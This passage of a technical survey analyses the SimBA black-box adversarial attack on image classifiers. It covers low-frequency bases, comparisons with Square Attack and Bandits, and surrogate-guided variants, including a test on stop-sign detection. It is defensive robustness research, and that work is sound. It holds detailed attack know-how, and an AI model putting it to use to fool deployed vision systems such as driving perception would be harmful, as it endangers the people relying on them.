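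Guo, Frank and Weinberger found that no single ratio was best throughout the low-frequency boundary attack. Larger blocks reduced the squared error quickly for about 2,500 iterations and then stalled, while smaller blocks started more slowly but eventually did better. Guo and colleagues therefore ran several copies of the attack with ratios from 1/4 to 1/32 and repeatedly dropped the less successful half. This large-to-small order is the reverse of SimBA-DCT's, which starts with a small block and enlarges it. The boundary attack has to shrink a large perturbation, so the order that suits it may not suit SimBA.

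### Small images

On CIFAR-10, SimBA-DCT's first block still contains 1/64 of all directions, so the gain is again 8√s, but the block holds less detail. On a 224 by 224 image, it includes waves with up to 27 half-cycles across the picture, enough to follow the outline of an animal's head, while on a 32 by 32 image it includes only up to 3, which can do little more than tint large areas. Much of what the classifier uses to tell a cat from a dog probably lies outside the smaller image's block, so s is likely to be smaller.

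Sharma and colleagues restricted a white-box attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to low frequencies, and each reduction in the number of frequencies weakened it. The attack succeeded on 54.6% of images with all 32 frequencies per side, 46.4% with 16 and 26.5% with 4. The setting with 4 per side has the same 48 directions as SimBA-DCT's first block. The network mislabels 12.9% of images without an attack, so 26.5% may overstate the restricted attack's effect.

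A restriction usually weakens a white-box attack, so this result alone does not prove that SimBA-DCT should lose to pixel SimBA. The comparison with ImageNet is more informative, because low frequencies sometimes helped against adversarially trained networks there but never did on CIFAR-10. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10's small images, which leave no room for a varied frequency spectrum. SimBA-DCT also needs slightly more queries than pixel SimBA on CIFAR-10. Together, these findings are good evidence that the advantage of low frequencies depends on image size.

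### Later attacks that use the same directions

Later attacks keep the low-frequency block but replace SimBA's one-vector-at-a-time search. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses the block in a label-only attack. It builds on HopSkipJump, which places an image on the decision boundary, adds small random perturbations and uses the resulting labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. QEBA draws these perturbations from a smaller space.

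Li and colleagues proved a result with the same form as the SimBA formula. With B small, mutually perpendicular probes from an m-dimensional space, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is

c√s × √(B/m)

where c is a constant between 2/π and 1. In the full space, s is 1 and m becomes D, so restricting the probes multiplies the cosine by almost exactly √(sD/m). The same trade-off therefore applies to an attacker who estimates gradients and to one who tests single vectors.

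Li and colleagues report that a space with 1/16 of the dimensions held half the gradient's length, or a quarter of its squared length. The formula then gives a gain of 2. They say the cosine rose from about 0.02 to about 0.06 with 100 probes, but their formula gives about 0.04, and at most 0.052 with the largest possible constant. They don't say which of their three spaces this measurement came from.

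If the 25% share at r = 1/4 came from the low-frequency space, it is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 40% at r = 1/8, because a larger block can't hold less of the same gradient than a smaller block inside it. The two figures come from different networks and from gradients taken at different points, but the flat-boundary estimate of 40% is probably too high. Even so, 25% is four times the share that low-frequency directions need to match pixel directions at r = 1/4.

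On ImageNet, Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 50 image pairs and counted a success when the L2 norm fell below about 12.3.

| Source of the random probes | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full space (HopSkipJump) | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Low-frequency DCT | 42% | 76% | 96% |
| Enlarged low-resolution noise | 40% | 74% | 98% |
| Main components of surrogate gradients | 36% | 74% | 98% |

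With 50 pairs, a difference of 2 percentage points is a single image, so the three smaller spaces are about equally good. Enlarging low-resolution noise also produces smooth patterns, which again suggests that smoothness matters more than the exact cosine formula. The space in the last row required gradients from five surrogate models on 280,000 images, and Li and colleagues suspect that this was still too few examples for a space of 150,528 dimensions. The DCT block did as well without any training data or surrogate models.

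*GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) still draws its probes from low DCT frequencies, with the same reduction factor of 4. It uses scores to estimate the gradient, finds a point on the decision boundary and then follows a curved path to a boundary point closer to the original image. On an ordinary ResNet-50, its untargeted version succeeded on 85.3% of images within 5,000 queries and an L2 norm of 2, compared with 75.8% for Square Attack, which changes random square patches. The two attacks also differ in how they search, so the gap can't be attributed to low frequencies alone.

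Reza and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet, the type of network Sharma and colleagues had used. In targeted attacks with 10,000 queries and a norm limit of 8, they succeeded on 39% of 100 images. On the ordinary ResNet-50, their success rate was 90.5% with the same number of queries and a tighter limit of 6. The architectures differ, but the large gap suggests that adversarial training may give low frequencies some protection when the perturbation must be small.

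## SimBA as a baseline in later comparisons

Researchers who propose a new attack usually run older ones on the same images to show how much the new one improves on them. An older attack is a good baseline if it is easy to run correctly and has so few settings that the result depends little on who tuned it. It also helps if the attack needs no surrogate model, because a researcher who adds one can then measure how much it helps.

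SimBA takes fewer than 20 lines of code, needs only a basis and a step size, and gets all its information from the target's scores. It also aims for both small perturbations and few queries, goals that other attacks tend to separate. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) left attacks that look for the smallest possible perturbation out of their comparisons, because these need many more queries than attacks that only have to stay within a norm limit. They made an exception for SimBA, which is still competitive on queries.

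Short code is an advantage because research software contains mistakes. The published code for Bandits selected the images to attack without standardising their pixel values, although the networks had been trained on standardised images. When Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected this, Bandits' failure rate fell from 9.7% to 6.8% on ResNet-50 and from 17.2% to 10.2% on VGG-16.

SimBA is easier to run than to compare with other attacks. The algorithm has no norm limit or query cap, so each researcher has to choose them, and those choices can determine which attack performs better.

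### A norm limit of 5 and 10,000 queries

Square Attack starts with a perturbation about as large as the norm limit allows. It then changes square patches at random positions and keeps each change that lowers the margin loss (the true-class logit minus the largest other logit). Its L2 version erases the change in one square so that it can make a larger change in another within the limit.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared their Square Attack with SimBA-DCT and Bandits in untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, limiting the perturbation to an L2 norm of 5 and each attack to 10,000 queries. They ran SimBA-DCT with the original code's default step size. On ResNet-50 and VGG-16, it started with 28 frequencies per side and added 7 at a time. On Inception v3, which takes larger images, it started with 38 and added 9 at a time. These numbers are close to 1/8 and 1/32 of the image's side,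 which supports reading Guo and colleagues' phrase "the first 1/8th of all frequencies" as 1/8 per side.

SimBA ran without a norm limit, and a run counted as a success only if the final norm was below 5. This is a reasonable way to apply the limit because SimBA's perturbation grows with each accepted step. A run that first fools the classifier at a norm of 6 would also have failed if it had been stopped at 5.

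The last column below is calculated from the other two. It counts each failure as 10,000 queries.

| Network | Attack | Failure rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Bandits | 9.8% | 1,486 | 2,320 |
| Inception v3 | SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 3,970 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 1,732 |
| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 6.8% | 939 | 1,555 |
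| ResNet-50 | SimBA-DCT | 12.7% | 582 | 1,778 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.7% | 616 | 682 |
| VGG-16 | Bandits | 10.2% | 511 | 1,479 |
| VGG-16 | SimBA-DCT | 7.9% | 452 | 1,206 |
| VGG-16 | Square Attack | 0.8% | 377 | 454 |

SimBA-DCT fails more often than the other attacks on Inception v3 and ResNet-50. It is the fastest on both models if only successful attacks are counted, but the slowest if failures are included.

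In 2019, SimBA-DCT succeeded more often than Bandits on ResNet-50. In this later comparison, Bandits succeeds on 93.2% of images and SimBA-DCT on 87.3%. Bandits improved because its settings or code were better, and SimBA-DCT did worse because it now had to stay within the norm limit that had always applied to Bandits. On VGG-16, SimBA-DCT fails slightly less often than Bandits, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

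### Why SimBA's query count looks low

If the default step size was 0.2, as in the 2019 experiments, a norm of 5 allows only (5 / 0.2)² = 625 accepted steps, unless clipping shortens some of them. At the earlier estimates of 1.54 to 5.5 queries per accepted step, 625 steps take about 960 to 3,400 queries. SimBA therefore tends to reach the norm limit long before 10,000 queries. An image that needs more steps counts as a failure and is left out of the average, which then covers only the easier images.

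The 2019 results for ResNet-50 suggest what the average query count leaves out. SimBA-DCT fooled 97.8% of images at an average of 1,283 queries without a norm limit, and 87.3% at an average of 582 with one. If the two experiments were otherwise alike, the 10.5% of images that the limit excluded would have taken an average of about 7,100 queries.

The limit is also stricter on Inception v3, because the same norm covers more values. If a norm of 5 is spread evenly over the image, each value changes by about 3.3 brightness levels at 224 by 224 pixels, but by only 2.5 at 299 by 299. This may be one reason SimBA-DCT failed on more than a third of the images on Inception v3. Square Attack also failed most often on this network.

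A smaller step might have helped. If an attack averages c queries per accepted step, a budget of B queries pays for B/c steps, which produce a norm of ε√(B/c). The norm limit ρ and the query budget then run out at the same time if

ε = ρ√(c/B)

With ρ = 5, B = 10,000 and c = 4, this gives ε = 0.1, so 2,500 accepted steps now fit within the limit. In the linear approximation, halving the step size also shortens the final perturbation by a factor of √2. The attack would therefore just succeed on an image that needs a perturbation of norm 7.1 at the default step size.

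It is hard to predict how many failures this would prevent. SimBA-DCT's first block has only 2,352 vectors on a 224 by 224 image, so a run with 2,500 accepted steps has to use higher frequencies, which are probably less effective. The smaller step would also raise the average query count, because easy images would take more steps and the average would now include some difficult images. SimBA-DCT could therefore look slower in the table even though it had become better at the task.

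### Results on the same images

Comparing average query counts for successful attacks is fairer when the averages cover the same images. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore recalculated the averages using only images on which all three attacks had succeeded.

| Network | SimBA-DCT, average | Square Attack, average | SimBA-DCT, median | Square Attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 647 | 352 | 552 | 181 |
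| ResNet-50 | 563 | 287 | 446 | 116 |
| VGG-16 | 421 | 217 | 332 | 80 |

On ResNet-50, Square Attack's average falls from 616 queries to 287 because the shared set leaves out images that at least one other attack failed to fool. The failure rates imply that the shared set holds between 80% and 87% of the images, so Square Attack needed an average of about 2,000 to 3,000 queries for the other images it fooled. SimBA-DCT's average hardly changes because nearly all the images it fooled are in the shared set.

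Square Attack needs about half as many queries as SimBA-DCT on average and about a quarter to a third as many at the median. This is good evidence that Square Attack is faster when the only requirement is to stay within a norm of 5.

However, SimBA probably produces smaller perturbations. Square Attack uses nearly the whole norm limit from its first query, while SimBA with a step of 0.2 reaches a norm of 2 after 100 accepted steps. In 2019, SimBA-DCT ended with an average norm of 3.06. Smaller perturbations help an attacker who wants to change the image as little as possible, but not one who only has to keep the norm below 5. Some of Square Attack's lead, especially in the first few hundred queries, therefore comes from using a larger perturbation.

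Testing several norm limits would show how much the choice of limit affects the comparison between SimBA and Square Attack. SimBA needs no extra queries for this test, because the norm at which an unlimited run succeeds determines whether it would have succeeded under any given limit. Square Attack has to run again for each limit, because it builds its perturbation around the limit from the start.

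The attacks also have different objectives. SimBA lowers only the true-class score, while Square Attack lowers the gap between that score and the highest score among the other classes. The comparison therefore reflects differences in both the search method and the objective.

### Adversarially trained MNIST models

SimBA did much worse on a network adversarially trained on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network was trained to resist perturbations with a limited L∞ norm, but the attacks were limited by L2 norm instead. PGD (projected gradient descent), a standard white-box attack, is less effective against this network because the network's gradients are a poor guide to larger changes, a problem called gradient masking.

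The table gives the network's robust accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack. A lower figure means a stronger attack. PGD had 100 random starting points per image, and the other attacks had 10,000 queries.

| L2 limit | PGD | Bandits | Pixel SimBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 59.8% | 80.1% | 87.6% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 36.0% | 32.4% | 75.8% | 2.4% |
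| 3.0 | 12.7% | 12.5% | 58.1% | 0.6% |

Poor settings are an unlikely explanation, because Andriushchenko and colleagues searched over all of SimBA's parameters before choosing pixel vectors in random order and a step size of 0.5. At that size, only 16, 25 and 36 full steps fit within the three limits. The basis has 784 vectors, so SimBA can make at most 1,568 trial queries, and it leaves most of the queries it is allowed unused.

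Gradient masking probably makes SimBA less effective too. If changing one pixel barely moves the score, each query provides little information, and SimBA may accept steps that contribute almost nothing. A smaller step would let it change more pixels, but each change would be even harder to detect in the score. Square Attack changes many neighbouring pixels at once, which may move the score when changing a single pixel does not.

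A weak baseline is especially misleading when researchers use it to test a defence. Testing this network only with SimBA at a limit of 2.5 would give a robust accuracy of 75.8%, but Square Attack reduces it to 2.4%.

### Pixel searches under an L∞ limit

Andriushchenko and colleagues reasonably left SimBA out of their L∞ comparison. The L∞ norm of pixel SimBA's perturbation equals its step size, so an L∞ limit also caps the step. A common limit is 4/255, or about 0.0157, and SimBA's usual step of 0.2 is nearly 13 times as large.

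In the linear approximation, pixel SimBA then needs 13 times as many accepted steps. The 2019 average of about 396 becomes roughly 5,000, which would take 11,000 to 21,000 queries at the earlier estimates of 2.24 to 4.2 queries per accepted step. The final L2 norm would be only about 1.1, although the L∞ limit allows up to 6.1 on a 224 by 224 image. SimBA would run out of queries with most of the image unchanged.

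A related attack gives some support for this estimate. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that goes through the pixels one at a time. For each pixel, it tries all eight ways of raising or lowering the three colour values by the full limit, and keeps the best one if it lowers the margin loss. The attack normally uses a surrogate model to order the pixels, but Wang and colleagues also tested a random order, which makes the method similar to pixel SimBA. They did not run SimBA itself.

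With a perturbation limit of 4/255 and 20,000 queries, the random-order version fooled ResNet-50 on 54.9% of ImageNet images. Using a surrogate to choose the order raised this only to 60.0%. The main obstacle is the query limit, because 20,000 queries cover 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels. When Wang and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries, the surrogate-guided version succeeded on 98.1% of images. On CIFAR-10, where 8,192 queries are enough to try every pixel, even the random order succeeded on every image, with an average of 2,220 queries.

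Square Attack does not have this problem because one query can change a whole patch. On ResNet-50, it succeeded on every image with an average of 73 queries, although its L∞ limit of 0.05 was about three times as loose. Adding pixel SimBA to the same table would mostly show how poorly single-pixel steps suit an L∞ limit.

An L∞ limit still helps an attack avoid notice. In a test with 30 people, Wang and colleagues found that 49 of 50 ImageNet images altered within a limit of 4/255 looked the same as the originals, compared with 20 of 50 altered without the limit. Pixel SimBA's steps of 51 brightness levels fall between these two conditions, so the test did not measure how visible they are, but it does show that changing few pixels is not enough to hide a perturbation.

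### Attacks on stop-sign detection

Applied studies often use SimBA to represent black-box attacks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) included it in tests of the widely used object detector YOLOv8 on photographs of stop signs. They describe SimBA as a strong baseline among black-box attacks.

In one later comparison, researchers retrained an object detector with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent altered copies of an image in similar ways, and then attacked it. They measured its performance with mAP50, which counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one enough. A version retrained on examples from a simple white-box attack scored 99.49% on clean images, 99.41% under SimBA, and 80.36% under random noise.

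The retraining cannot fully explain SimBA's weakness, because the same detector was still vulnerable to random noise. An attack that uses the detector's scores should do at least as well as noise of the same size. Probably either SimBA's perturbations were much smaller than the noise or its runs ended too early. Chen and colleagues do not state SimBA's basis, step size, norm limit or query budget, so we can't tell which.

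Applying SimBA to a detector also requires decisions that the original algorithm does not cover. A detector scores every box it predicts, and the attacker has to choose which scores to lower. Removing the highest-scoring box may leave another one around the same sign. Chen and colleagues describe only the classifier version, which uses a single true-class probability, so their figures are weak evidence of how well a version adapted to detectors would work.

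### Users who want the correct label

SimBA can also help a user get a correct label. In *Test-Time Collective Action*, Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026) considered people whose photographs an image service often mislabels. These users cannot retrain the service's classifier, but they can alter their photographs before uploading them, using SimBA as a targeted attack with the correct class as the target.

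A user can run SimBA alone, which takes new queries for each photograph. A group can instead pool its queries on public images, train surrogate models on the service's outputs, and compute one perturbation for each class. Every member can then add the perturbation for a photograph's class to that photograph without further queries.

Bhange and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They used 1,000 images from the ten classes on which the service did worst and treated each image as belonging to one user. The individual users ran pixel SimBA with caps of 100 to 8,000 queries. For each cap, the researchers looked for the smallest pool of queries that let the group match the individual users' accuracy.

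| Queries allowed per user | Accuracy with SimBA alone | Accuracy with pooling | Queries in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.1% | 57.1% | 500 |
| 500 | 61.4% | 66.4% | 1,508 |
| 2,500 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 14,293 |
| 8,000 | 97.9% | 83.0% | 22,000 |

Pooling seems to need far fewer queries up to an accuracy of about 83%, where it stops improving. In the case most favourable to pooling, with a cap of 700 queries, the individual users together needed 308 times as many queries as the group.

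Much of this advantage comes from the choice of SimBA. Bhange and colleagues repeated the test with a targeted version of Square Attack. At a cap of 500 queries per user, the group needed 37 members contributing all their queries, a pool of up to 18,500, instead of 3 members with SimBA. Even if all 1,000 individual users spent their full 500, they would use only about 27 times as many queries as the pool, compared with 282 times with SimBA.

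The larger pool also suggests how much the two attacks differ in query efficiency. In the SimBA comparison, pools of 14,000 to 22,000 queries gave accuracies of 82% to 83%. If the same relation holds, Square Attack reached about this level with 500 queries per user, while SimBA needed around 2,500. Bhange and colleagues note that their version of Square Attack used the margin loss, which may be less efficient than cross-entropy for targeted attacks, so the difference could be larger.

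The SimBA comparison overstates the group's advantage, because a weak individual attack makes pooling look better, yet they call it a conservative estimate. Their general conclusion still holds in the test with Square Attack, where only 37 of the group's 1,000 members contribute and the others can use the perturbations without contributing.

The reported number of queries for users attacking alone may also be too high. When the cap rises from 100 to 200 queries, only users whose photographs are still mislabelled can use the extra 100. At a cap of 100, 44.9% of users are in this position, so the average over all users should rise by at most 45 queries, but the reported average rises by 88. This could be explained if the average covered only photographs that were mislabelled at the start, which could be at most about half of the 1,000. The reported totals multiply this average by 1,000, so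 they would then be about twice the true totals, and correcting them would lower the ratio from 308 to below 160.

The norms are not comparable either. The group's perturbations had an L∞ limit of 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels. The description of the SimBA baseline gives a query cap but no step size or norm limit. With SimBA's usual step of 0.2, individual users could have changed single values by more than six times the group's limit.

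The implementation may also differ from Guo and colleagues' algorithm. On 32-by-32-pixel images, pixel SimBA runs out of vectors after at most 6,144 trials, but accuracy still rose from 95.6% at a cap of 6,000 to 97.9% at 8,000. If the attack ran on the images at their original size, it probably went through the pixels more than once, so the norm bound would no longer hold.

### What a fair SimBA baseline should report

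The most important settings for a SimBA baseline are the basis, step size, pixel scale and clipping method. For SimBA-DCT, the size of the first block of frequencies also matters and has to suit the image size. Starting with 28 frequencies per side works for a 224 by 224 image, but on a 32 by 32 image it keeps 77% of all directions, which removes most of the restriction to low frequencies.

The norm limit also needs adjusting to the image size. An L2 norm of 5 spread evenly over a 32 by 32 colour image changes each value by 23 brightness levels, about seven times as much as on a 224 by 224 image. The step size should then suit both the norm limit ρ and the query budget B, and ε = ρ√(c/B) is a reasonable starting point. If researchers tune their own attack but run SimBA at its defaults, their results partly reflect the difference in tuning effort.

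Comparisons between SimBA and other attacks should set the budget in queries. Square Attack makes one query per iteration and SimBA makes one or two, so a shared cap on iterations gives SimBA up to twice as many queries, and a graph plotted against iterations makes it look up to twice as fast as it is. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox can make this mistake easy because it caps SimBA's iterations, not its queries.

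Researchers who report average query counts need to state how they treat failed runs. Andriushchenko and colleagues average over successes only, but Wang and colleagues evidently include failures. When Wang and colleagues raised the cap on CIFAR-10 from 5,000 to 10,000 queries, GreedyPixel's success rate rose from 92.6% to 99.6%, and its average rose from 1,863 to 1,993 queries. Each newly fooled image must have taken more than 5,000 queries, so an average over successes alone would have risen to at least 2,083.

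This difference in method can have a large effect on the average. GreedyPixel's average of 13,152 queries on ResNet-50 includes the 40% of runs that failed. If each failure counts as 20,000 queries, the successful runs averaged only about 8,600. Readers who compare averages from two papers could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between the attacks.

The most useful record would list, for each image, the number of queries SimBA needed and the L2 norm of the successful perturbation. Readers could then calculate the success rate under a different L2 limit or a smaller query budget without rerunning the attack. They could also compare two attacks on only the images where both succeeded.

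Even with good settings, SimBA is unlikely to match the strongest attacks that use only scores. A smaller step might close some of the gap in failure rates on ImageNet, but Square Attack also used about half as many queries on images where both attacks succeeded. It also far outperformed a tuned SimBA on the MNIST network. SimBA remains competitive with Bandits on some networks, and it is a good control for measuring what a surrogate model or a new basis adds to the same search. Tests of whether a defence works or a new attack is efficient should also include at least one stronger baseline.

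## Variants that choose better directions or a better objective

An attacker can replace SimBA's set of directions, or the score used to decide whether to keep a step, without changing the rest of the loop. Most variants change the directions, usually using a surrogate model.

### Sampling pixels with a surrogate's gradient

Pixel SimBA is as likely to pick a value that has little effect on the network's output as one that has a large effect. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) proposed SimBA+ to correct this. The attacker computes a surrogate model's gradient at the image and draws each value with probability proportional to its gradient's absolute value. A Gaussian kernel then spreads the step over a small area around the chosen pixel, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. The attacker still queries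 the target to determine the step's sign.

By a rough calculation, this kind of sampling can cut the number of steps by at most about 36%. This assumes that the slopes follow a bell curve and that the surrogate's gradient has exactly the right sizes, in which case the average slope of a draw rises by a factor of π/2, or 1.57. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the measured saving was 14% to 18% of queries. The SimBA baseline in this test already used the Gaussian blobs, so the whole saving comes from the sampling.

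SimBA++ uses the signs of the surrogate's gradient, which SimBA+ ignores, by alternating SimBA+ with a transfer attack called TIMI. TIMI takes ten gradient steps on the surrogate, smooths each gradient with a Gaussian kernel, and adds a decaying sum of the earlier gradients so that the path doesn't change direction abruptly. SimBA++ uses one query to test the result and keeps it if the target's loss falls. It then takes SimBA+ steps for about 20 iterations before trying TIMI again.

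Yang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries, counting each failure as 10,000. LeBA, in the last column, also trains the surrogate during the attack.

| Target network | SimBA with blobs | SimBA+ | SimBA++ | LeBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 423 | 366 | 176 | 155 |
| ResNet-50 | 910 | 745 | 197 | 189 |
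| Inception v3 | 1,075 | 892 | 373 | 302 |
| Inception v4 | 1,486 | 1,236 | 583 | 473 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 2,195 | 1,892 | 952 | 837 |

The transfer steps save far more queries than the sampling does. They at least halve the average number of queries on every network because TIMI alone succeeds on 44% to 69% of the images, which lets SimBA++ finish many of them almost immediately. The single steps succeed on most of the remaining images, and SimBA++ reaches an overall success rate of 95.8% to 99.9%.

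These results depend on a loose norm limit of 16.37, which allows an average change of about 8 brightness levels per value. Even with this limit and a surrogate model, SimBA++ needed more queries on VGG-16 than Square Attack, which averaged 142 queries without a surrogate.

### Training the surrogate during the attack

Each trial step gives the attacker a small piece of information about the target's gradient. If the image changes by Δ and the log of the true-class score changes from log p to log p′, the difference is roughly the target's slope along Δ. LeBA (Learnable Black-Box Attack) uses these measurements to adjust the surrogate's parameters until its own slope agrees. It minimises the squared difference between

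gₛ·Δ and γ(log p′ − log p)

where gₛ is the gradient of the surrogate's log score and γ corrects for a difference in scale between the two networks. Suppose a step lowers the target's log score by 0.02, the surrogate predicts a fall of 0.03, and γ is 3. The surrogate's prediction should then have been 0.06, so LeBA makes its slope along that step steeper. It performs an update after every 24 stored queries. A second term, with a weight of only 0.01, pulls the surrogate's probabilities towards the target's.

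The gradient term accounts for most of the reduction in queries. On Inception v3, successful SimBA++ attacks averaged 296 queries. Training with the gradient term alone reduced this to 258, training on the probabilities alone to 277, and using both to 244.

The trained surrogate also helps on new images. On a second set of 1,000, it reduced SimBA++'s average for Inception v3 from 183 queries to 151. Without this training, SimBA++ had averaged 296 queries on the first set, so the choice of images affected the average more than the training did.

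LeBA's advantage can be larger after training on many images. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, trained it on 1,000 separate images before testing it. LeBA then needed a median of 8 queries on VGG-16, compared with 30 for SimBA++, and 27 on Inception v3, compared with 59. These medians exclude the training queries. At the average query count in the table, training on 1,000 images against VGG-16 would take about 155,000 queries, which is worthwhile only if the attacker wants to fool those images anyway or has thousands more to attack.

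### Directions that change the surrogate's outputs

Another way to use a surrogate is to leave the pixel basis altogether. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, observed that random noise in the pixels hardly changes a network's outputs. They proposed Output Diversified Sampling (ODS), which starts from a random change in the outputs and finds the image direction that produces it. The attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, adds up the surrogate's logits with these weights, and takes the gradient of the sum:

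q = ∇(w·f(x)) / ‖∇(w·f(x))‖

Here f(x) lists the logits, w lists the weights, and the division gives q a length of 1. SimBA-ODS tests +εq and −εq on the target, as SimBA does. It then draws new weights and computes a new direction at the current image, picking a surrogate at random each time if there are several.

With 1,000 classes, every such direction is a combination of only 1,000 class gradients, while the image has 150,528 values. The earlier formula for restricting the search to fewer dimensions gives a gain of √(150,528/1,000), or about 12, if the target's gradient is itself such a combination. With a real surrogate, these combinations capture only part of the target's gradient, so the gain is smaller. Even so, when Tashiro and colleagues used VGG-19 as the surrogate for ResNet-50, ODS directions spread the target's outputs about ten times as far apart as Gaussian noise of the same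 length. Surrogates with random, untrained parameters gave no such benefit.

They compared SimBA-ODS with SimBA-DCT on 300 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the target, four surrogates and a step size of 0.2.

| Attack | Goal | Success rate | Average queries | Median L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | Untargeted | 100% | 909 | 2.95 |
| SimBA-ODS | Untargeted | 100% | 242 | 1.40 |
| SimBA-DCT | Targeted | 97.0% | 7,114 | 7.00 |
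| SimBA-ODS | Targeted | 98.3% | 3,503 | 3.55 |

The text describes the saving in queries as a factor of 2 to 3, but the untargeted figures give a factor of 3.8. The perturbation norms also fall by about half, so SimBA-ODS doesn't save queries by making larger changes to the image.

An attacker may not have the target's training images. Tashiro and colleagues tested this case with the label-only boundary attack, using surrogates trained on 100 unrelated ImageNet classes. After 10,000 queries, the median perturbation norm was 0.98, compared with 0.57 for fully trained surrogates and 4.30 for random noise. Poorly matched surrogates can still supply good directions, though the experiment didn't measure how many queries they would save SimBA.

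### Where the norm bound is lost

SimBA's bound of ε√k requires perpendicular directions, each used at most once. SimBA+ doesn't meet this requirement because its blobs overlap and it can draw the same pixel again. For example, if the Gaussian kernel has a standard deviation of one pixel, blobs on adjacent pixels have a cosine of about 0.78. If these blobs are rescaled to length 1, two steps with the same sign produce a change of length 1.89ε, which exceeds the bound of 1.41ε for two steps.

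SimBA-ODS computes each direction from new weights at a new image, without making it perpendicular to the earlier ones, so it loses the bound and only the looser limit of kε holds. The directions may still be close to perpendicular in practice. A norm of 1.40 corresponds to 49 perpendicular steps of 0.2, and Lord and colleagues measured a median of about 109 queries in a similar test. That is about 2.2 queries per step, which is plausible for SimBA.

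Variants without the bound can still limit the perturbation's length by projection, which shrinks the perturbation whenever it exceeds the limit. Yang and colleagues print a formula that lengthens it instead, because it multiplies the perturbation by its length divided by the limit. With a limit of 16.37, a perturbation of length 20 would grow to 24.4. Multiplying by the inverse ratio correctly reduces the length to 16.37.

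Projection can also help ordinary SimBA. Suppose the perturbation is (3, 4, 0) and its length is limited to 5. A step of 2 along the third direction increases the length to 5.39, and projection shrinks the perturbation to about (2.79, 3.71, 1.86). If the third direction is steep enough, the score falls even though the earlier changes are smaller. SimBA can therefore continue after reaching the limit, gradually replacing weaker directions with stronger ones.

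Andriushchenko and colleagues checked the norm of SimBA's perturbation only after the run. Lord and colleagues object that this penalises SimBA for exceeding a limit it wasn't designed to meet. The objection is reasonable if the question is how well SimBA can do under a norm limit, but projection changes the algorithm, so results with and without it are worth reporting.

### Surrogate gradients first

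GFCS (Gradient First, Coimage Second), an attack by Lord and colleagues, steps along the surrogate's margin-loss gradient, testing both signs on the target. It tries ODS's random output combinations only if every available surrogate's gradient fails at the current image, and returns to the gradients once an ODS direction succeeds. ODS draws these directions from the coimage, the space of directions that change the surrogate's outputs. GFCS projects every trial image back within the norm limit.

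Lord and colleagues attacked 2,000 images per network, with ResNet-152 as the only surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries. The norm limit was about 12.3 for 224 by 224 images and 16.4 for Inception v3. The table gives median query counts.

| Attack | Step size | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-ODS | 0.2 | 117 | 91.5 | 275 |
| SimBA-ODS | 2.0 | 15 | 11 | 36 |
| GFCS | 2.0 | 6 | 4 | 18 |

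GFCS needs about a twentieth as many queries as the original SimBA-ODS, but most of this difference comes from the step size. In the linear approximation, making the step ten times as long cuts the number of steps tenfold and makes the final norm √10, or about 3.2, times as large. In practice, the longer step cut SimBA-ODS's queries by a factor of 7.6 to 8.3, and the norm limit was loose enough to allow the larger perturbations. With equal step sizes, using gradients reduces the median number of queries by a factor of 2 to 2.8.

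The fallback to ODS is essential for a high success rate. With one surrogate and no fallback, the attack fooled 58.6% of images on VGG-16, 75.9% on ResNet-50 and 38.3% on Inception v3. With the fallback, it fooled at least 98.6% of images on each network. Without the fallback, the attack did much better with four surrogates than with one, but still failed on about a fifth of images on Inception v3.

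Targeted attacks also depend more on the ODS fallback. More than half of them used it at least once, while many untargeted attacks needed only the loss gradient. GFCS still used far fewer queries than SimBA-ODS in both cases.

### Whether a better fixed basis exists

A surrogate gives new directions for every image, while SimBA's original bases stay the same. Guo and colleagues suggested that a better basis could make the attack more efficient. Lord and colleagues tested this with SimBA-PCA, which learns a basis from gradients.

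The researchers collected gradients of random class scores over a sample of images and used singular value decomposition to find the main patterns in them. The resulting directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so SimBA's norm bound still holds. SimBA-PCA tries them in order, starting with the one that accounts for the largest share of the gradients' total squared length. For comparison, the researchers also ran SimBA with the main patterns of the images themselves, with pixels, and with cosine waves.

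The photograph patterns beat pixels, and the gradient patterns beat both. But the cosine basis, with a suitable number of frequencies, matched or slightly beat the gradient patterns. GFCS was far more efficient than all four. Lord and colleagues conclude that the cosine basis seems to reach the limit of what SimBA can do with one fixed orthonormal basis.

QEBA gives some independent support for this conclusion, because its low-frequency directions also did as well as patterns learned from surrogate gradients. However, both experiments used much the same method to learn their patterns, and a larger sample or a different method might produce a better basis. There is stronger evidence that adapting directions to the image helps. A fixed basis provides the same directions for every image, but the gradient differs between images and changes during the attack.

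### Learning from earlier queries

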